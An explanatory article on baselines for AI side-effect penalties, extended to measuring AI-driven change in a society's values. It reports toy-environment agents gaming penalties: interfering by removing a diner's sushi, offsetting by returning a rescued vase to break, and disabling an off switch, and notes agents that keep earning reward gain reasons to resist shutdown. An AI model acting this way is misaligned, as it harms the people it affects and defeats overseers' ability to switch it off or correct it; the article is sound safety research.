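# Baselines in AI side-effect penalties and their use for judging AI-driven change in collective values

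## Side-effect penalties and the question of values without AI

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by letting it try out actions and giving it a numerical reward that depends on the results. A side-effect penalty, or impact penalty, is an amount that designers subtract from this reward when the agent changes its surroundings. To compute the penalty, they compare the actual world with a baseline, such as the world at the start or the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing. Researchers have tried several baselines, mostly in small simulated environments, and each led to a different kind of bad behaviour.

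Judging whether AI has changed a society's values also requires choosing a baseline, because the answer depends on what the society is compared with. Very little published work extends baselines from single agents to whole societies, so much of the connection between the two is inference.

### The vase and the omelette

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined a side effect on the AI research podcast AXRP as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use two examples to separate side effects from intended effects. In the first, an agent has to get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The agent breaks the vase if it walks straight ahead, but a short detour would save it. In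 the second, an agent has to make an omelette, which requires breaking some eggs. Both agents do something irreversible, but only breaking the vase is a side effect, because the omelette can't be made without breaking the eggs.

Listing every side effect to penalize takes a great deal of human effort, even for one room. A designer who subtracts points for a broken vase must also account for the lamp, the carpet and perhaps a cat. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes this difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The task part is fairly easy to write down, since the designer built the agent for that task. The environment part has to cover everything else the agent should leave alone. An impact penalty is a rough substitute for the environment part that replaces the list with a general rule to change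 little.

A flat ban on irreversible change would be too strict. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state will never break an egg, no matter how large the reward. A penalty is more flexible because the agent can still make a change when the reward outweighs the penalty.

### Putting a price on change

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. A state s describes the environment at one moment, including where the agent stands and whether the vase is whole. An action a is something the agent can do in that state, and it leads to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. The reward r(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a do-nothing action, or "noop", which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step.

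At each time step t the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

or, without the time marks, r(s, a) − β · d(s; s′). The reward r is for the task. Inside d, the letter s stands for the state that the action has led to, and s′ for the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two into a number, and β is the weight of that number against the task.

An example with invented figures shows how the weight β works. Suppose the agent gets 10 points for reaching B and loses 1 for each step. The straight path takes 4 steps and the detour 6, so without a penalty the agent scores 6 by walking through the vase and 4 by going round it. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 0.5 and β = 10, the straight path scores only 6 − 5 = 1, and the agent takes the detour. If the omelette is worth 50 points and the broken eggs also count as 0.5, cooking still scores 45, so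 the agent cooks. Any β between 4 and 100 gives the right behaviour in both cases, because the agent breaks the vase if β is lower and leaves the eggs alone if it is higher.

Finding such a weight is harder when nobody knows the right behaviour in advance. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent, which represented what the designer wanted. A designer outside the laboratory has no such measure. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. They call the weight λ and loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. They also divide the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue a set of other goals if it does nothing, so that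 a given λ means roughly the same thing in different environments. In their simulated grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never completed its task.

### Three worlds to compare with

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the designers deployed the agent. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

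All three baselines have known weaknesses. With the starting-state baseline, an agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes it did not cause, which researchers call interference. The inaction baseline can reward offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects, even those people wanted. The stepwise inaction baseline misses delayed effects unless designers add inaction rollouts, forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still compares these three baselines and adopts the stepwise one.

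Turner and colleagues connect each baseline with an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that the world is already set up well for the correct goal, whatever that turns out to be. A designer who uses the inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will set the world up well if the agent stays out of them. The stepwise baseline allows for processes that keep readjusting to the agent's actions, including the responses of people nearby.

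### Measuring the distance

Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of baseline and the choice of deviation measure as separate decisions, because some bad behaviour comes from the baseline and some from the measure, and any baseline can be combined with any measure. They compare three measures, all of which depend on what the agent could still do from a given state.

The simplest is unreachability. Let R(x; y) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y:

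R(x; y) = the maximum, over all ways of behaving, of the expected value of γᴺ

Here N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. With γ = 1 only the chance of ever arriving matters, so in a world without randomness R is either 1 or 0. Unreachability is then

UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

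that is, the difficulty of getting from the actual state back to the baseline state.

Relative reachability takes every state into account, and not only the baseline state. It is the average loss of reachability across all n states x in the environment:

RR(s; s′) = (1/n) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The third measure, attainable utility, comes from Turner and colleagues. It replaces states with goals. Take m different reward functions, and let Vᵢ(s) be the most that the agent could earn from state s onward if reward function i were its only goal. Then

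AU(s; s′) = (1/m) · Σᵢ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

The formulas for relative reachability and attainable utility also treat gains differently. The "max" in relative reachability makes it a truncated difference, which counts only losses, while the vertical bars in attainable utility make it an absolute difference, which counts both gains and losses. Designers can use either kind of difference with either measure.

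Suppose a world contains two vases, which the agent can break but cannot mend. This world has four possible states: both vases whole, only vase 1 broken, only vase 2 broken, and both broken. Krakovna and colleagues compute relative reachability for the cases in the first and third rows of the table below. The remaining entries follow from the same formulas, with γ = 1 for reachability. The table uses two illustrative goals for attainable utility, "keep vase 1 whole" and "keep vase 2 whole". Each goal gives 1 point per step while its vase is whole, with a discount factor of 0.9, so a vase that stays whole forever is worth 10 points.

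| Baseline state | Actual state | UR | RR, truncated | RR, absolute | AU, truncated | AU, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both whole | Vase 1 broken | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both whole | Both broken | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 10 | 10 |
| Vase 2 broken | Vase 1 broken | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Both broken | Vase 1 broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 5 |

Unreachability gives the same penalty for breaking two vases as for breaking one, because a single irreversible action already brings the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues saw this in a test where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it sideways. Neither push lets the agent restore the original layout exactly, so unreachability was 1 in both cases, and the agent took the shorter route and left the box stuck in the corner, whichever baseline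 the researchers used. With relative reachability or attainable utility, it pushed the box sideways.

In the last row of the table, both vases would have broken without the agent, but the agent saved one. Truncated measures give a penalty of zero here, while absolute measures penalise the agent for saving the vase.

Despite this apparent argument for truncation, Turner and colleagues have a reason to count gains as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off to correct it. An agent that disables the switch can achieve far more than one that is off, so its options have grown, and a measure that counts only losses adds no penalty. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this for the inaction baseline. The agent disabled its off switch with truncated relative reachability or attainable utility, but not with the absolute versions. However, the absolute versions also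 discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

In small worlds, at least, attainable utility can discourage side effects without carefully chosen goals. Turner and colleagues drew goals at random, without any information about what the designer wanted, and found that as few as five were enough. They attribute this to overlap between goals. Breaking a vase hinders every goal that involves vases, so an agent that keeps many options open will probably keep the important ones open too. It is doubtful how far this result generalizes. On AXRP, Krakovna said that a measure that is both useful and free of human values is probably impossible. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Someone would mind only if the water were special, and distinguishing that case from the ordinary one requires information about human preferences.

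### What happens by default

In side-effects research, a baseline describes what happens by default, not a standard the agent ought to meet. For example, if a cat is going to knock over a vase at noon whatever the agent does, the inaction baseline contains a broken vase at one o'clock. The designers include the breakage only so that they do not penalise the agent for what the cat did. Krakovna explained on AXRP that the inaction baseline separates what the agent causes from what it does not, and that any difference from the default world counts as the agent's effect. The starting-state baseline does not make this distinction.

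Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the baseline in side-effects research is a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not a value against which to evaluate performance. Their own theory does use the world without the agent to evaluate performance. They define baseline value as the value the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent, and treat it as the threshold between beneficial and detrimental performance. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below this threshold, but not catastrophically.

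Marklund and colleagues need a reward function that represents what people want to use the no-agent world as a threshold, whereas an inaction baseline requires only a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In their worked example, they also assume that human activity tends to improve the world when no agent is present, which is why falling below the no-agent path looks so bad. They acknowledge that one can contrive cases where people make things worse and the no-agent value is negative. An agent could then exceed the baseline and still leave people badly off.

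Even in side-effects research, the choice of default involves some judgement. Lindner and colleagues, following earlier work by Rohin Shah and others, note that penalising change makes sense because people have usually already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A designer who penalises every departure from the default therefore assumes that the default is tolerable. If it is not, comparing against the baseline still correctly identifies what the agent changed, but the size of the change is a poor guide to whether it was bad.

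### From one agent to a society

Most work on AI alignment aims to build systems that act in accordance with human values. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects that these values change, and that AI may be one cause. He uses the term "performative target shift" for the possibility that an AI system's actions influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate the system. For example, he suggests that widespread contact with AI may gradually make people more accepting of AI systems that act on their own. Großmann does not measure this effect, but experiments have found similar effects on a small scale. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a randomised study of 200 adults, found that conversation with a chatbot temporarily shifted people's value priorities toward personal concerns.

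This makes agreement between an AI system and the public harder to interpret. If a system matches what people value today, it may have learned their values well, or earlier systems may have moved people toward what such systems tend to produce. To tell the two apart, one would want to know the no-AI path, which is the course collective values would have taken without AI. Collective values here means the distribution of value priorities and moral views in a population at a given time.

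Values still change on the no-AI path. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems help form the preferences that developers try to match, but they also survey many other ways preferences change. Values differ between generations, partly because people grow up in different economic conditions, and they shift as people age. Schools and public health campaigns change preferences on purpose. The no-AI path is therefore a default, like the broken vase at one o'clock, and not a record of what people "really" value, untouched by outside influence.

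One recent model contains such a path explicitly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, simulate a population in which every person has a personal AI assistant. A person's values are a list of numbers, and at each time step they change for four reasons:

new values = old values + random exploration + social influence + AI influence + learning from the environment

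Social influence moves people's values toward those of their neighbours, and learning moves them toward the values that work best in current conditions, which drift over time. The AI term is α · (M − V), where V is the person's present values and M is the assistant's running estimate of them. Because M averages over the past, the assistant pulls its user's values back toward those they held earlier. Setting α to zero removes the AI term, and the simulation then produces a no-AI path for values.

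In this model AI slows value change. For a single user and steadily drifting conditions, Tomašev and colleagues derive the lag in the user's values as (α + λ) / (λ · w) times the drift per step, where λ is here the speed at which the assistant updates its estimate and w is the speed at which the user learns. At their default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the user is 40 steps' worth of drift behind. Setting α = 0, which removes the AI term, reduces the lag to 20. Both the size and the direction of this effect depend on the model's equations, which give an assistant no way to push its user toward something new. The modellers can calculate a no-AI path because they wrote the other terms themselves, but nobody has the corresponding equation for a real society.

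The parts of a side-effect penalty have rough counterparts at this scale. This is an inference from research on agents, not a published result.

| Training an agent | Judging a society |
|---|---|
| The agent | The AI systems in use, taken together |
| The state of the world | Collective values |
| The world had the agent done nothing | The no-AI path |
| The deviation measure | The rule that turns a difference in values into a number |
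| The impact penalty | A verdict on how far AI has changed values |

The last row is the loosest match. Training an agent with a penalty makes the penalised actions rarer, but a verdict that AI has moved public opinion by five points has no such effect until someone acts on it, for instance when a regulator sets a limit or a company retrains its model. Until then, AI systems have no incentive to game the verdict, and a bad baseline leads only to a wrong conclusion. If a company trained its models to keep the measured difference small, the verdict would become a penalty, and incentives to interfere or offset could return.

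### An invented society

A simple example with invented figures allows the baselines to be compared on the same numbers. In one society, 40% of adults hold a particular value when AI systems come into wide use. Without AI, support would rise by 1 percentage point a year as younger people replace older ones. AI adds another 0.5 points a year. After t years, support is therefore 40 + 1.5t per cent, compared with 40 + t per cent on the no-AI path. After ten years, the figures are 55% and 50%.

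The particular value does not matter, and it is better left unspecified because readers will be tempted to call the extra five points progress if they approve of the value and manipulation if they disapprove. The baseline shows only that the extra points exist.

The example is easier than any real case. Its two rates are constant, additive and known, whereas in a real society only the 55% could be observed. AI could also work in the other direction, as in the model of Tomašev and colleagues. If it slowed the rise by 0.5 points a year, support would reach 45% after ten years, again five points from the no-AI path. An absolute difference is five in both versions, but a truncated difference that counts only lost support is zero when AI adds to the rise and five when AI slows it.

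A five-point gap also doesn't measure how many people AI has influenced. AI may have won over 5 adults in every 100 and left the rest unchanged, or won over 20 and turned 15 others away.

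## Comparing with the state of the world at the start

The starting-state baseline is the only one of the three that someone can observe. A designer records the state of the room when the agent begins work and compares every later state with that record. The inaction and stepwise inaction baselines both require a forecast of what would have happened if the agent had not acted, and the forecast may be wrong. For a society, the equivalent record is an opinion survey taken before AI systems came into wide use. In the invented society, that survey gives 40%.

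### Being able to go back

The baseline comes from work on safe exploration, the problem of letting a robot try unfamiliar actions without wrecking itself. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that most exploration algorithms assume a robot can get from any state to any other and so recover from every mistake, which is not true of a helicopter that crashes. They call a way of behaving δ-safe if, whenever someone recalls the robot, it can return to its home state with probability at least δ.

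*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains a robot to return to a starting state by itself. One policy attempts the task, and a second is rewarded for returning the robot to states that are likely at the start, such as standing upright. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how well the second policy could recover from it. If the estimate is too low, the robot abandons the attempt and goes back. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned as much reward as ordinary training, with half as many manual resets.

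Eysenbach and colleagues reason that reversible actions are safe because the robot can always undo them. This reasoning holds for a puck, which stays where it is until the robot pushes it, so the robot caused any difference from the start. Krakovna and colleagues agree that the starting-state baseline works well when the agent is the only source of change.

### Preferences in the arrangement of a room

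Another reason to respect the starting state is that people have usually arranged it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the middle of the room. Alice has been walking around the vase for some time, and it is still whole. If she did not care about vases, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does. It learns little about whether she cares about carpets, because they would look the same whether she did or not.

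Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, makes this inference by searching for the reward function under which the observed state is most probable:

θ* = the θ that maximises p(s₀ | θ)

Here s₀ is the state in which the robot starts work, and θ is a list of weights for how much Alice cares about each feature of the room. To compute the probability, the algorithm considers all the ways Alice could have acted before the robot arrived.

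One of their tests shows how this differs from penalising every departure from s₀. They added a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. An agent penalised for any difference from the starting features broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The algorithm of Shah and colleagues gave no weight to the train's location, because it did not help explain the starting state, and the robot left the train alone.

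Krakovna and colleagues nevertheless expect this method to cause interference in changing environments, since it also relies on the starting state. It caused none in the toy train example, but Shah and colleagues had given the algorithm an exact model of how the train moves. They acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping things close to s₀, which can conflict with the robot's task.

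Marklund and colleagues extend this idea to what happens after an agent becomes available. People keep improving their surroundings, so later events also contain information about what they want. This is a reason to compare the world with the agent to the world as it would have developed without it.

### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues designed a small environment to test how the starting-state baseline works when the world changes on its own. In it, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner at the end. The dish moves one square to the right each time the agent acts, and the diner eats the sushi if it arrives.

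The agent receives 50 points for reaching a goal square, whatever happens to the sushi, and the episode then ends. It can go left and then down, leaving the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square, which moves the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps, and the agent loses no points for taking steps.

A simplified calculation shows how the penalty affects this choice. Ignore the agent's own position and suppose that the dish has only four possible states: on the first square of the belt, further along it, off the belt, or eaten. Suppose also that the agent can put a removed dish back, but only further along. All four states are reachable at the start. With γ = 1, the formulas for unreachability (UR) and relative reachability (RR) then give these deviations from the starting state:

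| What happened to the dish | States still reachable | UR | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diner ate it | Eaten | 1 | 0.75 |
| The agent took it off the belt | Off the belt, further along, eaten | 1 | 0.25 |

Under relative reachability, the agent lowers its penalty by taking the diner's food. Reducing the weight β does not prevent this, because the two routes earn the same reward and even a tiny penalty determines which one the agent takes.

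### How the experiments worked

The agents learned by tabular Q-learning. Each agent kept a table estimating the total reward that would follow each action in each state, and it corrected these estimates as it gained experience. Krakovna and colleagues trained each agent for 10,000 episodes. All of its actions were random at first, and the share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 episodes. The researchers combined each baseline with each deviation measure and averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds.

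Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents with a hidden performance measure from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments that researchers still use. In the box test, according to figures in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), pushing the box into the corner earns the agent a visible reward of 45 but a hidden score of only 35, while the safe detour earns 43 on both. Krakovna's team rescaled the hidden score so that 1 stood for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad behaviour that each environment was meant to reveal. They chose the weight β for each penalty by its average score over the last 100 episodes.

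In the sushi environment, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, because the agent took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, since it had nothing to gain from the sushi and left it alone most of the time. The penalty therefore made the agent's behaviour worse. The score of 0 was the best across eight values of the penalty weight β, so none of them prevented the interference. Discounting the measures, or counting gains as well as losses, made little difference. With either of the other two baselines, the same measures scored close to 1.

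Turner and colleagues found the same problem in a different environment, where a pallet is moving towards a person and the agent can block it. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet. They also point out that a clock's moving hands count as a deviation from the starting state, although nobody wants an agent to stop them.

The baseline worked in some tests. All the starting-state penalties did well when the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. Results on the off switch were mixed. With this baseline, the agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested left the switch alone, but the agent that Turner and colleagues tested disabled it unless the penalty was so heavy that the agent also couldn't complete its task. By 2021, recent work mainly used the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, according to Lindner and colleagues.

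### Why unreachability left the sushi alone

The unreachability penalty did not lead to interference in the sushi environment, even with the starting-state baseline. Once the belt has moved, the agent cannot restore the original layout, so unreachability is 1 whether or not the diner eats the sushi. The agent had no reason to interfere because the penalty was the same either way, not because the penalty distinguished the diner's actions from the agent's.

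The protection would disappear if the agent could restore the starting state. For example, if a button returned the dish to its first square, the agent could lower its unreachability penalty by pressing the button repeatedly, and the diner would never eat.

### Change that would have come anyway

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference formally. With the reward for the task removed, only the extra reward meant to prevent side effects remains. The agent has an incentive to interfere if it could then earn more than it would by following a default such as doing nothing.

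Their simplest example has two states. The world starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 by default, after which there is no way back. The agent can prevent the move. Its extra reward depends on how well it could carry out an unknown future task, which is to reach state 0 with probability F(0) or state 1 with probability F(1). The agent gains by holding the world in state 0 whenever

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

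With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the task of reaching state 1 is at least a hundred times as likely as the task of reaching state 0. Staying in state 0 keeps both tasks possible but adds a short delay, so the agent interferes under most assumptions about future tasks.

This extra reward has much the same effect as a starting-state baseline, although it contains no baseline. The options available at the start are fixed, so rewarding an agent for the options it still has is close to penalising it for those lost since then. In the sushi environment, the agent with this reward interfered once per episode on average. When Krakovna and colleagues compared its options with those it would have had by doing nothing from the start, the interference stopped.

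The underlying problem is one of arithmetic. Let x₀ be some quantity at the start, xₜ its actual value at time t, and yₜ the value it would have had without the agent. Then

xₜ − x₀ = (xₜ − yₜ) + (yₜ − x₀)

The starting-state baseline measures the left side. The first bracket is the agent's effect, and the second is the change that would have happened without the agent. An agent can influence only the first bracket, so it gets the smallest total by making its effect cancel the second.

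### Fifteen points in the invented society

The same arithmetic applies to collective values, though no published study has tested this. In the invented society, the deviation from the starting state is 15 points after ten years, but AI contributed only 5 of those points.

The next table compares four possible effects of AI on the same society.

| Effect of AI per year | Support after ten years | Deviation from the start | True effect of AI |
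|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.5 points | 55% | 15 | +5 |
| None | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| Takes away 0.5 points | 45% | 5 | −5 |
| Takes away 1 point | 40% | 0 | −10 |

AI with no influence on anyone's values still gets a deviation of 10. AI that slows the rise in support gets a smaller deviation, and AI that stops the rise gets the smallest, even though it changes the outcome twice as much as the AI in the original example. To hold support at 40%, it would have to cancel the whole effect of generational replacement, perhaps by talking young adults out of a value they would otherwise have held.

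If a company trained its models to keep the deviation small, the models would gain by holding support at 40%, just as the agent in the restaurant gains by keeping the sushi from the diner. Even without such training, the measure would favour the assistants in the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, which pull users back towards their earlier values, over having no assistants.

### Value change before chatbots

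Real values can change as quickly as those in the invented society. *A liberalisation in attitudes?* (Clery, 2023) reviews four decades of British Social Attitudes, a survey by the National Centre for Social Research. In 1983, 17% of respondents thought that a sexual relationship between two people of the same sex was never wrong, and by 2022 the figure was 67%. Over the same period, the share who would allow an abortion when the woman decides on her own that she does not want the child rose from 37% to 76%. These increases average about 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points a year. Comparison with a snapshot from the start of a typical decade would therefore have shown 10 to 13 points of change, none of it caused by chatbots. The later years were not entirely free of AI, however, because recommendation algorithms were already in use.

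Clery describes several possible causes. In a generational effect, older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Each new generation in Britain has been less religious and better educated. The share of people with no religion rose from 31% in 1983 to 50% in 2022, and the share with a degree from 7% in 1985 to 27% in 2019. In a period effect, an event such as a new law or a public controversy changes the views of all generations at once.

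Both kinds of change appear in the United States. According to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, generational replacement accounts for most of the long-run liberalisation in American opinion since 1972. Same-sex marriage is an exception: support rose by about 30 points within each generation after 2004. Rosenfeld, in *Moving a Mountain*, puts overall support at 11.6% in 1988 and 59.2% in 2016.

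Period effects make the result depend heavily on the date of the snapshot. British acceptance of same-sex relationships was 47% in 2012, according to *Rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships* in the Church Times. *Has the UK's acceptance of gay relationships 'peaked'?* in The Week reports that it reached 68% in 2017 and then slipped to 66%. The 2022 figure of 67% is therefore a rise of 20 points from a 2012 snapshot but a fall of 1 point from a 2017 snapshot. Opinion can also reverse quickly. Clery found that support for letting people change the sex on their birth certificate fell from 53% to 30% between 2019 and 2022.

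These are unusually large movements. Rosenfeld treats same-sex marriage as a possible outlier, since earlier research found that most American opinions stay fairly stable on average. Downey, in *Sexual morality*, notes that nearly all Americans disapprove of extramarital sex and that this has barely changed in more than 50 years. For such a value, a snapshot would have approximated the no-AI path well. But nobody can be sure which values will stay stable over the next decade.

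### What a snapshot is good for

An advantage of a snapshot is that nobody can adjust it by changing a forecast. Suppose two analysts study the invented society and see only that support has reached 55%. One believes support would have risen by 1.5 points a year without AI and concludes that AI had no effect. The other believes it would have risen by 0.5 points a year and attributes 10 points to AI. A company that sells AI systems has a reason to prefer the first forecast. With the starting-state baseline, both analysts get a rise of 15 points, and anyone can check that figure against the original survey.

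An analyst could still manipulate the comparison by choosing whichever starting year gives the most convenient answer, because AI entered society gradually, whereas an agent has a definite moment of deployment. Survey wording can also change. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) describes an accidental change to the same-sex marriage question in the 2021 and 2022 data from the General Social Survey, a major American survey. Such problems are easier to detect than a biased forecast, because the dates and the wording are on record.

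The starting state can also be the right comparison for people who want a particular value to stay as it is. Someone who cares about public opposition to torture will regard a fall from 90% to 80% as a loss, whether or not AI caused it. If opposition were falling without AI, this person might even welcome a system that held it up. Preventing change, which counts as interference in the restaurant, would then be the system's purpose. But the starting state would be serving as a standard for how much opposition there should be, and the 10-point fall would still not measure AI's effect.

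Holding all values at their starting level is harder to justify. Shah and colleagues' argument offers little help, because it uses the state of a room as evidence of what its occupants want. When the state is people's values, it shows only what they valued on the day of the survey, not whether they would want to keep those values. Holding all values fixed would preserve whatever the population happened to believe when AI arrived. This form of lock-in also arises when designers train a system to satisfy a user's initial preferences. Anyone who wants to hold a value fixed therefore needs a reason specific to that value, such as the harm that would follow if support for it fell.

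## Comparing with a world in which the system never acted

The inaction baseline leaves out the change that would have happened anyway, so the deviation is only the agent's own effect.

This baseline removes the reason to interfere. In the sushi restaurant, the diner also eats the sushi in the imagined world where the agent does nothing. An agent that leaves the dish alone therefore gets no penalty for the eaten sushi, and it cannot lower its penalty by taking the dish away.

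Krakovna and colleagues could compute what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, rather than estimate it, because they gave their agents a perfect model of the environment.

### Never switched on, or switched on and idle

Researchers have defined inaction in two ways. In the first, from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) compare the actual world with one in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it, so that this second world has a real chance of occurring. The AI has a low impact if the world in which the signal gets through is likely to resemble the world in which it doesn't.

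Later work mostly assumes that the agent is on but takes the do-nothing action at every step. The baseline state at time t is then the state reached from the initial state after t do-nothing actions. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that if chance plays a part, the baseline is a range of possible states. They suggest that doing nothing could also mean returning an empty string, which would suit a system that produces text. For some agents, such as one driving a car, doing nothing is dangerous.

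The two definitions can give different answers because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can influence its environment just by being present. Burglars may avoid a building if they know that a robot guard is running, even if the robot never moves. Their absence counts as the robot's impact if the robot is off in the baseline, but not if it is on and idle. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. The box is meant to prevent effects that come from the AI's existence rather than its decisions, not to restrain it.

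For a society, the no-AI path corresponds to the never-switched-on definition. The idle version would be a world in which AI systems exist and everyone knows about them, but they return blank answers. Companies would still have built data centres, and people would still have argued about AI. If 1 of the 5 points in the invented society came from such arguments, the society would deviate by 5 points from the no-AI path but only 4 from the idle version.

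Armstrong and Levinstein also expect that if their AI failed to start, its designers would try again. Similarly, if one company's model failed, society would probably not remain without AI for long. A no-AI path therefore has to leave out all AI systems for the whole period. Marklund and colleagues do something similar in their theory. They separately describe how the world changes when nobody deploys an agent, so they do not need a do-nothing action.

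### The vase on the conveyor belt

The best-known failure of the inaction baseline comes from another of Krakovna and colleagues' small environments. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent receives 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses none for moving, and each episode lasts 20 steps. The task is easy, and an agent with no side-effect penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

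With the inaction baseline, many of the agents took the vase off the belt, collected the 50 points, and then put the vase back so that it broke, a behavior called offsetting. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. The agent receives its reward only once but is penalized at every step until the vase is broken.

A simplified calculation with invented timings shows why the agent puts the vase back. Suppose the vase can be on the belt, off the belt, or broken, and the agent can move a whole vase on or off the belt but cannot mend a broken one. All three states are reachable from a rescued vase, but only the broken state is reachable from a broken one. Under absolute relative reachability with γ = 1, the deviation is therefore 2/3 at every step after the baseline vase breaks.

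Suppose that happens at step 5. An agent that keeps the vase safe is penalized for the 16 steps from 5 to 20, a total of about 10.7β. An agent that puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8 is penalized for only 3 steps, a total of 2β. With β = 1, the first agent finishes with 39.3 points and the second with 48.

Adjusting the weight β doesn't save the vase. For any positive β below 25, the agent does best by rescuing the vase and putting it back. Above 25, it does best by never touching the vase, which then breaks on its own.

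### Which penalties led to offsetting

Offsetting also requires a deviation measure that penalises the rescue. The table below combines the results of Krakovna and colleagues with deviations calculated for the simplified example, at a step after the vase has broken in the baseline. The discounted rows use γ = 0.99 and assume that the agent would need four steps to break the rescued vase.

| Deviation measure | Deviation for a rescued vase | What the agent did in the experiment |
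|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | 0 | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, truncated, undiscounted | 0 | Kept the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, absolute, undiscounted | 0.67 | Put it back |
| Unreachability, discounted | 0.04 | Put it back |
| Relative reachability, truncated, discounted | 0.01 | Put it back |
| Relative reachability, absolute, discounted | 0.68 | Put it back |

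Without discounting, an agent that has rescued the vase has lost no options, because it can still let the vase break later. Unreachability and truncated relative reachability are therefore both zero. The agent has no penalty to offset, so it leaves the vase where it is.

Discounting adds a small penalty for the time needed to reach the broken state. Using an absolute difference adds a larger penalty for the options that the rescue created. Even a deviation of 0.01 is enough to make the agent put the vase back, because it has already collected its reward and moving does not reduce that reward.

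Krakovna and colleagues tested attainable utility only with discounting. Its absolute form also led to offsetting, but its truncated form sometimes avoided it. This surprised the researchers, who thought the agent had probably not finished learning.

Only unreachability and truncated relative reachability reliably protected the vase, but unreachability failed the box test and truncated relative reachability failed the off-switch test. With the inaction baseline, no measure passed all four tests (sushi, vase, box and off switch). Undiscounted measures also do not penalize changes that the agent could reverse, however inconvenient those changes are for people nearby.

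Another remedy is to change the task reward. Lindner and colleagues explain that designers usually reward an agent for completing a task but not for the consequences, which are often the reason for the task. Here, the designer rewards the agent for removing the vase from the belt, although the purpose is to have a whole vase. In the simplified example, if the agent instead received 5 points for every step on which the vase was safe, it would keep the vase for any β below 7.5.

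Lindner and colleagues worry that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that follows from finishing the task. They also note that some tasks have no clear finished state to reward, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens a door to go shopping, for example, should close it again. Naiff and Goel consider offsetting much more dangerous when it comes long after the original change, because people may have made decisions that depend on it. An agent that built a footbridge years ago could lower its penalty by demolishing it, even though families have since moved to the far side.

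### Counting people's reactions

The inaction baseline protects what people would have done anyway, but not what they do in response to the agent. Suppose a robot clears the snow from a path and the neighbours start walking to the shops. They would have stayed at home if the robot had done nothing, so their walks and purchases all count as deviations from the baseline, and the robot could lower its penalty by locking the gate.

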